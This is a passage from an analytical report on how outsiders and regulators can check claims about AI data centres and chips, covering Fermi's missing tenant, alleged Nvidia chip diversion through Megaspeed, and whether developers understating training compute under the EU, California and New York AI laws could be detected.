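The short seller Fuzzy Panda also disputed Fermi's progress in a report that April. Fermi's shares had already fallen 34% four months earlier, after a prospective tenant withdrew, so neither that report nor the satellite images can explain the fall. Fermi had announced a $150 million funding agreement with the tenant, which it did not name, in November 2025. Neugebauer told an analyst that the negotiations were only three weeks behind schedule. Three weeks later the tenant's exclusive right to negotiate ran out, and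 the tenant withdrew two days after that, in December.

To foresee that, investors needed to know what the tenant was thinking, which satellite images could not show. Hardly any outsider could ask, because Fermi kept the tenant's name secret. Business Insider reported that Neugebauer had identified the tenant as Amazon, which Fermi then denied.

Shareholders sued in January 2026, alleging that Fermi had overstated demand from tenants and concealed how much it relied on one tenant's money. On 30 March the company said it still had no tenant, and its chief financial officer said it would not spend heavily on construction until it found one. Thomas calculated that if Fermi had signed a tenant in April and then built as fast as Crusoe, which opened its buildings 13 months after starting work on them, its first buildings would open in May 2027, about a year late. That estimate is generous to Fermi,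 because Crusoe's first phase supplied 200 megawatts, a fifth of what Fermi had promised for 2026.

### Did Nvidia's Chinese business fall to zero?

Nvidia said that its business in China had gone to zero after the United States tightened export restrictions in April 2025. That October, the *New York Times* reported that American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. They suspected it of helping Chinese customers obtain advanced chips. A month later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion", according to *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026).

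Sampling is a sensible way to look for diversion, but it can easily miss some. Suppose that one data centre in 20 had sent its chips elsewhere, and that Nvidia inspected ten at random and never made a mistake. The chance of finding nothing wrong would be:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

On 13 May 2026 the activist short seller Culper Research alleged that China had still accounted for over 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the financial year 2026. Compute revenue is roughly Nvidia's sales of AI chips and the systems built around them. Culper claimed that some of the chips had been smuggled into China and that others had gone to companies in Southeast Asia that served Chinese customers. It disclosed that it had bet against Nvidia's shares and warned that it would probably trade them immediately after publication.

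Its best evidence came from company filings. Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later. Nearly all of the increase was $2.9 billion in "refundable deposits" from a source not named in the accounts. Megaspeed had passed on about the same amount to subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix in Malaysia.

In June 2024, two months before it started operating, Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. By March 2025 Apex owed Alibaba $4.2 billion and had paid $4.1 billion in advance to suppliers or other firms. Culper concluded that Alibaba had secretly financed Megaspeed.

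That inference is reasonable, because a company doesn't usually pledge everything it owns to a stranger. But the filings don't name Alibaba as the source of the deposits. Nvidia had defended Megaspeed as having "no China shareholders". That could be true even if Alibaba had supplied all the money, because a lender is not a shareholder. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully.

Culper also used trade records, which show that Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of goods between December 2024 and January 2026. Of this, $4.0 billion came from Aivres Systems, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. The Chinese state owns a third of Aivres, whose parent is on an American trade blacklist. The records help to show that a company with apparent Chinese financing bought a lot of Nvidia hardware, but not that the hardware later went to China.

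The hardware may have stayed in Malaysia, with Chinese customers using it over the internet. American export rules in 2025 did not generally forbid Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, and large refundable deposits would be a natural way to reserve them. Culper counted such demand as Chinese, while Nvidia could count it as a sale to Southeast Asia. Some of the gap between "zero" and "over 20%" may therefore come from Culper and Nvidia counting different things.

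The direct evidence of diversion was weaker. Bridge Data Centres had reportedly dropped Megaspeed as a tenant in April 2026 without giving a reason. One anonymous source told Culper that Megaspeed had installed "dummy servers" there and sent the real ones elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and Culper stood to gain if readers believed it.

### How far the records support 20%

Megaspeed alone is much too small to produce Culper's estimate. If Speedmatrix's imports made up 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue, that revenue would have been:

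$4.6 billion ÷ 0.20 = $23 billion

Nvidia's compute revenue for the year was well over $100 billion, so Speedmatrix's imports would have come to less than 5% of it. The true share is lower still, because the imports cover 14 months and their value includes server parts that Nvidia did not make. Culper described Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Other Megaspeed subsidiaries may have bought more, but most of the 20% would still have to come from other intermediaries or from smuggling, so the documents on Megaspeed could be accurate even if the total is wrong.

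The dates explain little of the disagreement. According to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), the financial year ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so up to a quarter of it fell before the April restrictions took hold. Suppose that sales were even over the year and that Chinese demand stopped completely at the end of April. To reach 20% for the whole year, China's share in those first three months would have needed to be:

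20 ÷ 25 = 80%

That is not believable, so either a good deal of Chinese demand continued after April or Culper's estimate is too high.

In 2025 Nvidia stopped classifying sales by the customer's billing address and began to use the country of the customer's headquarters. This removed Singapore from its published breakdown (The New Indian Express, *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, 2026). An audit expert quoted in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) called the timing "curious". The new method may be more informative about a Chinese group that orders through a Singapore office, but neither method would reveal the Chinese customers of an intermediary headquartered in Singapore.

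### Imports after the ban

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysian trade records showed Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips a year earlier, five months after the ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarised the findings. The price comes to:

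$787 million ÷ 17,544 ≈ $44,900 per chip

An Nvidia spokesman said that the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, had since allowed the company to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. That could explain a few of the chips, but hardly all 17,544. If those chips were replacements for one in ten of Megaspeed's, it would already have owned about 175,000. At the same price, those would have cost nearly $8 billion, far more than the $4.6 billion of goods that Speedmatrix imported over 14 months. More plausibly, another company, such as a server maker, sold Megaspeed the chips despite the ban or had agreed to sell them before the ban.

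Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 more chips through hardware partners than Nvidia had told American officials. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, so it may not know where all of them end up. In that case, its assurances about diversion deserve less weight, because it can't confirm the location of chips that are missing from its list.

Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Their answers resemble those of the merchants who had never heard of Al Alam, Wirecard's partner in Dubai. But with two such answers out of eight, an innocent mix-up is much more plausible than it was for the answers the *Financial Times* got in 2019. Nvidia declined to comment on the two operators. In December 2025 it had told Bloomberg it had checked more warehouses where the missing hardware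 was stored, but it didn't say how many chips it found.

### What the governments already knew

After a week of heavy press coverage, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had noticed suspicious activity on its own and had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

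The authorities suspected Megaspeed at least nine months before the *New York Times* report and more than 16 months before Culper's. Unlike BaFin with Wirecard, officials seem to have suspected the company before outsiders did, and the outsiders mainly added detail about the financing and imports.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that its police and customs service had begun investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025. They were looking for false declarations about purchases of servers, which had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and might then have gone somewhere else. Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025. Two governments becoming suspicious separately is better evidence than one following the other's lead, but it doesn't prove that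 the suspicion is correct.

In February 2026 the Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences connected with the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six people besides Huang were still under investigation that November.

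Journalists also examined how the American inquiry had been run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a *New York Times* report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given permission. The agents refused a meeting. Some officials feared that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had told the agents to handle the case by the book. The joint statement doesn't mention the emails and presents the transfer as the next step after the June visit. The departments might not have published any dates without the press coverage, since they wrote that they don't usually comment on current investigations.

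No charges or court filings against Megaspeed were public on 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). That week, news emerged that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia. McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt (2026) linked the subpoenas to Megaspeed in *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company*. A source in AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) said prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, not as the focus of the investigation.

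The SEC has separately begun an early inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. Its exact subject is unclear, and it may end without charges. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Shareholder Suit as Congress Schedules Huang Interview* (2026) reported a proposed shareholder lawsuit. Nvidia has set up a board committee to oversee export controls and says it is cooperating with the investigations. None of these authorities has endorsed Culper's 20% figure.

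### Why the share price does not settle it

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of affairs, including one with Alice Huang. American intelligence suspected her of working for China, but China denies the allegation. By 15 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 27.9% from their May peak, and Fortune wrote that Culper's bet had paid off. Culper deserves some credit for calling the relationship "uncomfortably close" six months earlier, though it had not shown that there was an affair. Its estimate of Chinese revenue was a separate claim.

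What happened next helps to separate the two. Nvidia's shares lost more than 20% in the week to 20 November. On 23 November the board reinstated its chief executive, and by midday the shares were up about 34%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Even if they had lost 25% the week before, that rise would have recovered all of it:

0.75 × 1.34 ≈ 1.01

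That morning, investors had learned who would run the company and that the US government saw no security risk in it, but nothing new about Chinese demand. If the week's fall was mostly due to investors believing that a fifth of compute revenue was at risk, the reinstatement should not have reversed it. The market's reaction in May, when investors first read Culper's report, would be a better guide to how far the report persuaded them.

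### Which checks are hardest to fool?

| Method | Clearest result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the other party to a deal | Lenovo denied selling Media Stream AI any GPUs | The other party may be secret, silent or involved |
| Looking at the site | Fermi had started no buildings by April 2026 | A finished building may contain no working chips |
| Following filings and trade records | Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of goods, mostly from a maker of Nvidia servers | Goods can move again after they enter a country |

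Asking the other party is the easiest of these checks, and a flat denial is hard to explain away. It suits disputes like the one over a customer contract at SharonAI, a company that rents out GPUs, because the other party to a contract always knows its terms. But that party may have promised not to discuss it. It may also profit from the deal, in which case its confirmation is much weaker evidence than a denial. Lenovo's answer was useful partly because Lenovo would normally be pleased to announce an order for 10,000 GPUs.

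Looking at a site works best against exaggeration. A data centre needs buildings, cooling and a great deal of power, and a company can't easily explain why its stated address has none of these. The check is much weaker once a building exists. If the story about dummy servers is true, an inspector who counted the boxes would have left satisfied, like the bank analysts who toured Wirecard's offices in Asia. To detect the dummies, an inspector would have to switch the machines on, or at least compare their serial numbers with the seller's records.

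Outsiders can use trade records to measure quantities without the company's cooperation, and anyone who doubts the result can buy the same records and repeat the work. Bloomberg used trade records to challenge Nvidia's count. But importers can misdescribe their goods, and smugglers will not accurately declare what they export.

How much a site visit can prove also depends on what the company is suspected of. Kenna named the places where his chips were supposed to be, so reporters could test his claim by going there. When somebody has diverted chips, an empty rack proves little, because the owner can say they are in another warehouse. The investigator has to find the chips themselves, which may be in a country that won't help.

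Even the police can struggle to check what companies declare about their servers. Singapore's investigators said they couldn't rely on the companies' declarations and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up. They asked Supermicro, an American server maker, for information, but it cooperated only to a limited extent. From September 2025 they asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times for help with the company, but had received little by November 2026.

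## Whether outsiders could catch a developer that understates its training compute

Reporters caught Media Stream AI by looking for chips and buildings that weren't there. When a developer understates its training compute, the chips do exist and may be in plain view, so an outsider has to show that the developer used more of them on a particular model than it admits.

### What the laws ask for

The lowest compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's text of the act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission, with evidence, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August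 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines under *Article 101*, including for misleading information.

*California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same number. Both laws put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

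| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Must the developer report its compute? | Yes, to the Commission | No | No |
| What the public can see | A list of models with systemic risk | A report on each model, without its compute | A similar report, and a list of large developers that have filed |
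| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's public report includes a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. New York also requires a statement of the developer's addresses, main owners and contacts, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for leaving false information uncorrected. Neither law requires developers to disclose how much compute they used to train the model. A developer could therefore hide a large training run in either state without publishing a false number, by acting as if the law did not apply to it. Investigators would then lack the kind of published figure that they were able to test at Luckin.

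Developers are most tempted to understate their training compute when it is near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The biggest developers are so far above the threshold that denying they had crossed it would be pointless, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

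Even an honest figure has some slack in it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let a developer use any method of estimation as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could in good faith have used:

8 × 10²⁴ × 1.3 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is just over the line. The guidelines also leave some computing out of the total, such as safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a larger "parent" model, and the compute that trained the parent doesn't count towards the small model. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP on a parent and 5 × 10²⁴ on a small model, including the compute for generating the parent's answers. The developer can correctly report the small model as below the threshold, though the parent is far above it. An outsider who knew only how heavily the data centre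 had been used might accuse the developer of lying.

### What a power supply can prove

Power is the easiest thing to find out about a data centre, because it needs substations, cooling equipment and usually permits. Take a site with 100 megawatts. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training, needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included. The site can therefore run about 70,000 of them:

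100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71,000 chips

Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed for 90 days, the most the site could do is:

70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This ceiling is good evidence against an exaggerated compute claim. If the developer said it had used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model there in 90 days, that would be five times what the site could deliver. H100s can run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and EU rules count those operations equally, but even then the site could deliver less than half of the claimed compute.

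The ceiling is almost useless for checking a claim of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a quarter of what the site could do. The developer may have used the other chips to serve users or train other models, or left some idle. To prove that the developer understated its compute, an outsider would need a floor, meaning the least compute the model could have used.

A ceiling can clear a developer, however. Turning the calculation round gives the smallest site that could reach each threshold in 90 days:

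| Threshold | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | about 3,200 | about 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) | about 32,000 | about 45 megawatts |

A developer with only 10 megawatts could not have crossed the US threshold in that time, but it could easily have crossed the EU one. It could also have crossed the EU threshold with half the chips in twice the time. Satellite analysts mostly study sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones can sit inside ordinary commercial buildings, so they would probably miss a site used for a training run just over the EU threshold.

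### How far off outside estimates are

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what satellite images can show. In one example, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up that summer. The builder may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the announcement seems to have been premature.

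The other example was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 GPUs. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts. A second substation of about the same size had appeared nearby, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's later statements. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 200,000 GPUs would need 280 megawatts, close to the planned total of 300.

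Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, estimates a site's power by counting its cooling units. It put Colossus at 200 to 500 megawatts. In a study, the Federation of American Scientists considered that range consistent with the planned 300 megawatts, though the study's author had worked on Epoch's project. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter very sceptical of the AI boom, cited an Epoch figure of 425 megawatts for the same site and called Epoch "uniquely terrible" at such estimates.

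If 300 megawatts is right, 425 is about 40% too high. But 300 megawatts is what the utility agreed to supply from the grid, and the site also had its own gas turbines, so the real capacity may have been higher. A 40% error would be tolerable for checking whether a developer had exaggerated its compute. It hardly matters for catching an understatement, because an outsider who knew the exact power would still not know what the chips had been used for.

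Adding up a company's capacity across many sites is harder than measuring one site. Microsoft said it had added about 4 gigawatts in two years, but the newsletter Where's Your Ed At could find only about 342 megawatts at the company's two best-publicised new sites. Microsoft promised to answer the newsletter's questions but didn't. The company may have exaggerated, or it may have capacity that the newsletter couldn't find, including space it rents from others. The same difficulty would help a developer hide compute. The newsletter also converted Microsoft's claim into about 284,600 H100s, which implies over 10 kilowatts per chip. A server with eight H100s uses roughly that much, so the number of chips should have been about eight times higher.

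Professional trackers disagree too. In April 2026 Bloomberg published an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts of American data centres due to open that year were under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied for the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, that two cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts between them. They thought Sightline had mostly tracked large public announcements, many from inexperienced developers, and had missed much of the real construction.

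SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, so it had a reason to find fault, and readers can't check its totals because only paying clients can see the data for each site. It also pointed out that its own forecast for the largest companies had moved by only about 1% in six months, but that doesn't show the forecast was accurate. Its best evidence was about individual sites. In September 2025, an executive said that a 50-megawatt building at a New Jersey data centre was about to be delivered. SemiAnalysis's image from mid-December showed workers still installing the cooling for the second half of the building.

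Estimates of training compute have their own problems. Besides counting chips and hours, one can multiply the size of a model by the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it reads. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, that the two methods can give results that differ by a factor of two for the same model.

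The gap can be larger. The European Commission published worked examples for eight small models without naming them. For one with a billion parameters, it multiplied the hours of chip use by an assumed 50% of peak speed and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the other formula, the model would have had to read:

6.5 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 108 trillion tokens

That is three times as many as any other model on the list for which the Commission gave a number. Most likely the chips ran at much less than 50% of their peak, or the hours included work that the second formula leaves out. If the Commission's own example can be off by a factor of three, an outsider whose estimate is three times the developer's figure has reason to ask questions but hasn't shown that the developer lied.

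### Two low figures that outsiders tested

The most famous low figure in AI came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose technical report of December 2024 put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. When investors took notice in January 2025, they worried that developers would need far fewer chips than expected. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion.

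DeepSeek got its $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated plainly that this covered only the official training of V3. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, as well as what DeepSeek had paid for its chips. A few days after the crash, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both figures could be true, though many readers took the estimate as a refutation. V3's training used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000. SemiAnalysis had shown that DeepSeek was a much richer company than the $5.6 million suggested, but not that the training run had cost more.

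A better test is to see whether DeepSeek's details fit together. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the chips could have performed at most 10²⁵ FLOP in the hours DeepSeek reported. They would have run at about 33% of that peak, which is ordinary. To hide that V3 had crossed the EU threshold, DeepSeek would have had to leave out about two thirds of the compute.

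The agreement between the two methods makes DeepSeek's claim plausible but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek released the model itself, so anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders have to trust the company's figures for tokens and hours. A developer could understate both by the same proportion and the two methods would still agree, much as Luckin's false costs matched its false sales. Few developers disclose even this much. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that among the companies with the newest reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training.

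Outsiders had more success with another low figure, the number of gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the permits available in 2024 were for 15 temporary turbines. Campaigners had the site photographed from an aeroplane in the spring of 2025, and the pictures showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and that July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

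So outsiders can catch an understatement in the right conditions, and here they did it without a short seller. The permits gave a public number, the turbines stood outdoors where a camera could count them, and people nearby cared about the air they were breathing. Training compute doesn't meet the first two conditions, though some people may care whether the figures are accurate.

Thermal images can show whether a turbine is running, while an ordinary photograph shows only that it is there. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using thermal images on data centres as well. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images that show features as small as 3.5 metres across. It might reveal that a supposedly idle building is in use, which would help expose a developer that falsely denied having a working data centre. But the heat looks the same whether the chips are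 training a model or answering questions.

### Who would gain from proving it

Suppose a listed AI developer has annual sales of $20 billion and a market value of $500 billion, and has hidden a training run from the EU. The largest fine would be $600 million:

$600 million ÷ $500 billion = 0.12%

If the shares fell by only that much, the fund in the earlier example, with its $50 million short position, would make $60,000 from research that had cost $3 million. The shares would have to fall 6% for the fund to recover that cost. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for a violation, would have no visible effect on the share price. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

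The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost the developer far more than the fine and could also move its shares. And investors can react strongly to a small lie, as they did to the first report of Wirecard's forged contracts in Singapore. But those contracts had inflated revenue, so investors had reason to doubt the rest of the accounts. A developer that understates its compute isn't exaggerating anything that shareholders are paying for, and some might even be pleased to learn that it had built a bigger model than its rivals believed.

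Short sellers have no good way to bet against many AI developers. DeepSeek has no publicly traded shares. A developer that belongs to a large technology group makes up a small part of the group's value, so a scandal over one model would barely move the group's share price.

An investigator could also profit by buying shares in another company whose price the false claim has pushed down. Someone who could have proved on 27 January 2025 that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was false could have bought Nvidia's shares cheaply and then published the proof. Such opportunities are rare, because most reports to a regulator are confidential and don't move any share price. This one was also poor, since Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day without anyone refuting DeepSeek.

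If Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the stock market, short sellers could bet against a leading developer whose main business is AI. False statements to investors would also become riskier for the company. Wirecard agreed to KPMG's special audit because its shareholders pressed for one. But Anthropic's outside shareholders might have little power to act on a critic's findings beyond selling their shares, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board.

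Competitors have a steadier motive, because a developer that pays for safety tests and incident reports is at a disadvantage if a rival avoids them by lying. The developer may also hire the rival's former staff, who know how large the training runs were, although confidentiality agreements would make that knowledge risky to use. The AI Act lets companies that build products on a developer's model complain formally to the Commission, but gives a direct competitor no equivalent right. A hidden training run would be a good story for a journalist whatever happened to the shares, and the journalist would only need a source who had the documents.

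### The people who hold the records

Several groups outside a developer's management each have some of the information needed to check its compute claims. Chip sellers know how many chips they delivered, and electricity companies know how much power a site drew and when. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company knows how many it used, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them, which is a sign of a large training run. The developer's own engineers know which model the chips were used to train.

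That last group is the main reason for optimism, because a big training run is hard to keep to a few people. Suppose 200 employees know its true size and each has a 1% chance of reporting a false figure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With only 20 such people, the chance falls to 18%. Colleagues do not decide independently, since the same fear or loyalty can silence all of them, so 87% is too high.

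The engineers know how much compute the model took, but they may not know what the company told the regulator. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so it won't publish the figure, and engineers who haven't seen it can't tell whether it is false. Wirecard's legal staff, by contrast, could compare the forged contracts with the company's public statements. The EU's public list of models with systemic risk helps. An engineer who knows that a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and finds it missing from the list has good reason to be suspicious, and so does a reporter who hears about it. New York's list of developers is less useful, because it doesn't say which models they have trained.

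Cloud records are usually less conclusive than a bank's reply to an auditor. They give only an upper limit on training compute, because they show how many chips a customer rented but not what the customer ran on them. Erben and colleagues think more detailed data, such as the traffic between chips, could distinguish training from other work, but a determined developer could still split a run between several cloud companies. Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud provider. Relying on those records would be somewhat like relying on Wirecard's trustee, because they would not come from an independent source. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to get the records.

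Sellers' records can be incomplete too, as Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips seems to have been. Electricity data is harder to falsify. Training tends to keep chips busy day and night, while demand from users rises and falls, so a long stretch of constant load might reveal a training run. But an operator can also produce a constant load by filling the hours of low demand with other work.

The Commission is in a much better position than any outsider because it can demand documents. Erben and colleagues suggest that it compare the developer's estimates from both methods and treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a breach. That would catch a developer that falsified its figures carelessly, but they concede that it can't detect fraud if the developer invents all the inputs consistently, because checking them directly would require access to the hardware.

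The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute, and it can do so even if nobody has notified it of the model. This removes much of the benefit of understating compute, and outsiders can help by testing any public model. Test scores also allow a rough estimate of compute, because models trained with more of it generally do better. The estimate becomes less reliable as developers learn to achieve the same results with less compute, and a distilled model can score well with very little. But if a supposedly small model performs as well as the largest ones, the Commission has grounds to examine it and doesn't have to prove how it was trained. California defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a high score there wouldn't replace proof of how much compute the developer used.

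### Protection, rewards and audits

California's new protection for employees who report violations covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on a computing cluster, and knows exactly how large a training run was, may not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, the California State Assembly noted. Other employees can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The new protection applies to reports made to the authorities or within the company, not to the press, so someone who took documents to a newspaper, as Pav Gill did at Wirecard, could not rely on it.

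The EU's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues propose secure channels for employees of both developers and cloud companies. Including cloud staff is sensible because they can see a customer's activity and don't depend on that customer for their salary.

Protection only limits what a whistleblower loses. A reward could make up for the remaining losses, as it seems to in American healthcare, where employees revealed a much larger share of frauds than in other industries. If rewards were 15% to 30% of the fine, as under the False Claims Act, the largest possible reward for a single violation in California would be $300,000, which many senior AI engineers earn in less than a year. The same 15% of a $600 million European fine would be $90 million. Rewards would therefore give employees in California little incentive to report unless fines rose.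 The SEC already pays for tips that lead to large penalties, but only for breaches of securities law, so a tip about a false compute figure would qualify only if the figure had also misled investors.

An independent audit would be a fairly strong check on runs at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a weak one at the European threshold of 10²⁵. An auditor could add up all the hours that a developer's chips were available and ask what each block of hours was for. The 100-megawatt site in the example has about 150 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 46% of them, which the developer could hardly pass off as maintenance or small experiments. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use less than 5%, which the developer could easily spread across other categories.

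The audit would also have to avoid EY's mistakes. Cloud and electricity companies should send their records straight to the auditor, and preferably someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditor. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company to confirm their usage. Honest developers might like this because it would let them prove their figures cheaply, and refusing would then look odd. The researchers also discuss chips that record their own activity for inspectors, but the technology for a complete system was not ready in 2025. An early draft of California's law required audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final text doesn't.

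An easier step would be to publish each model's compute in broad bands, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. This would reveal little to competitors, and it would give engineers, rivals and reporters a claim they could contradict, which they now lack. Publishing bands would not expose a model that the developer never declared. California could consider such ideas when its Department of Technology recommends whether to change the law's definitions, which it must do by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The California Legislature told the department to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.
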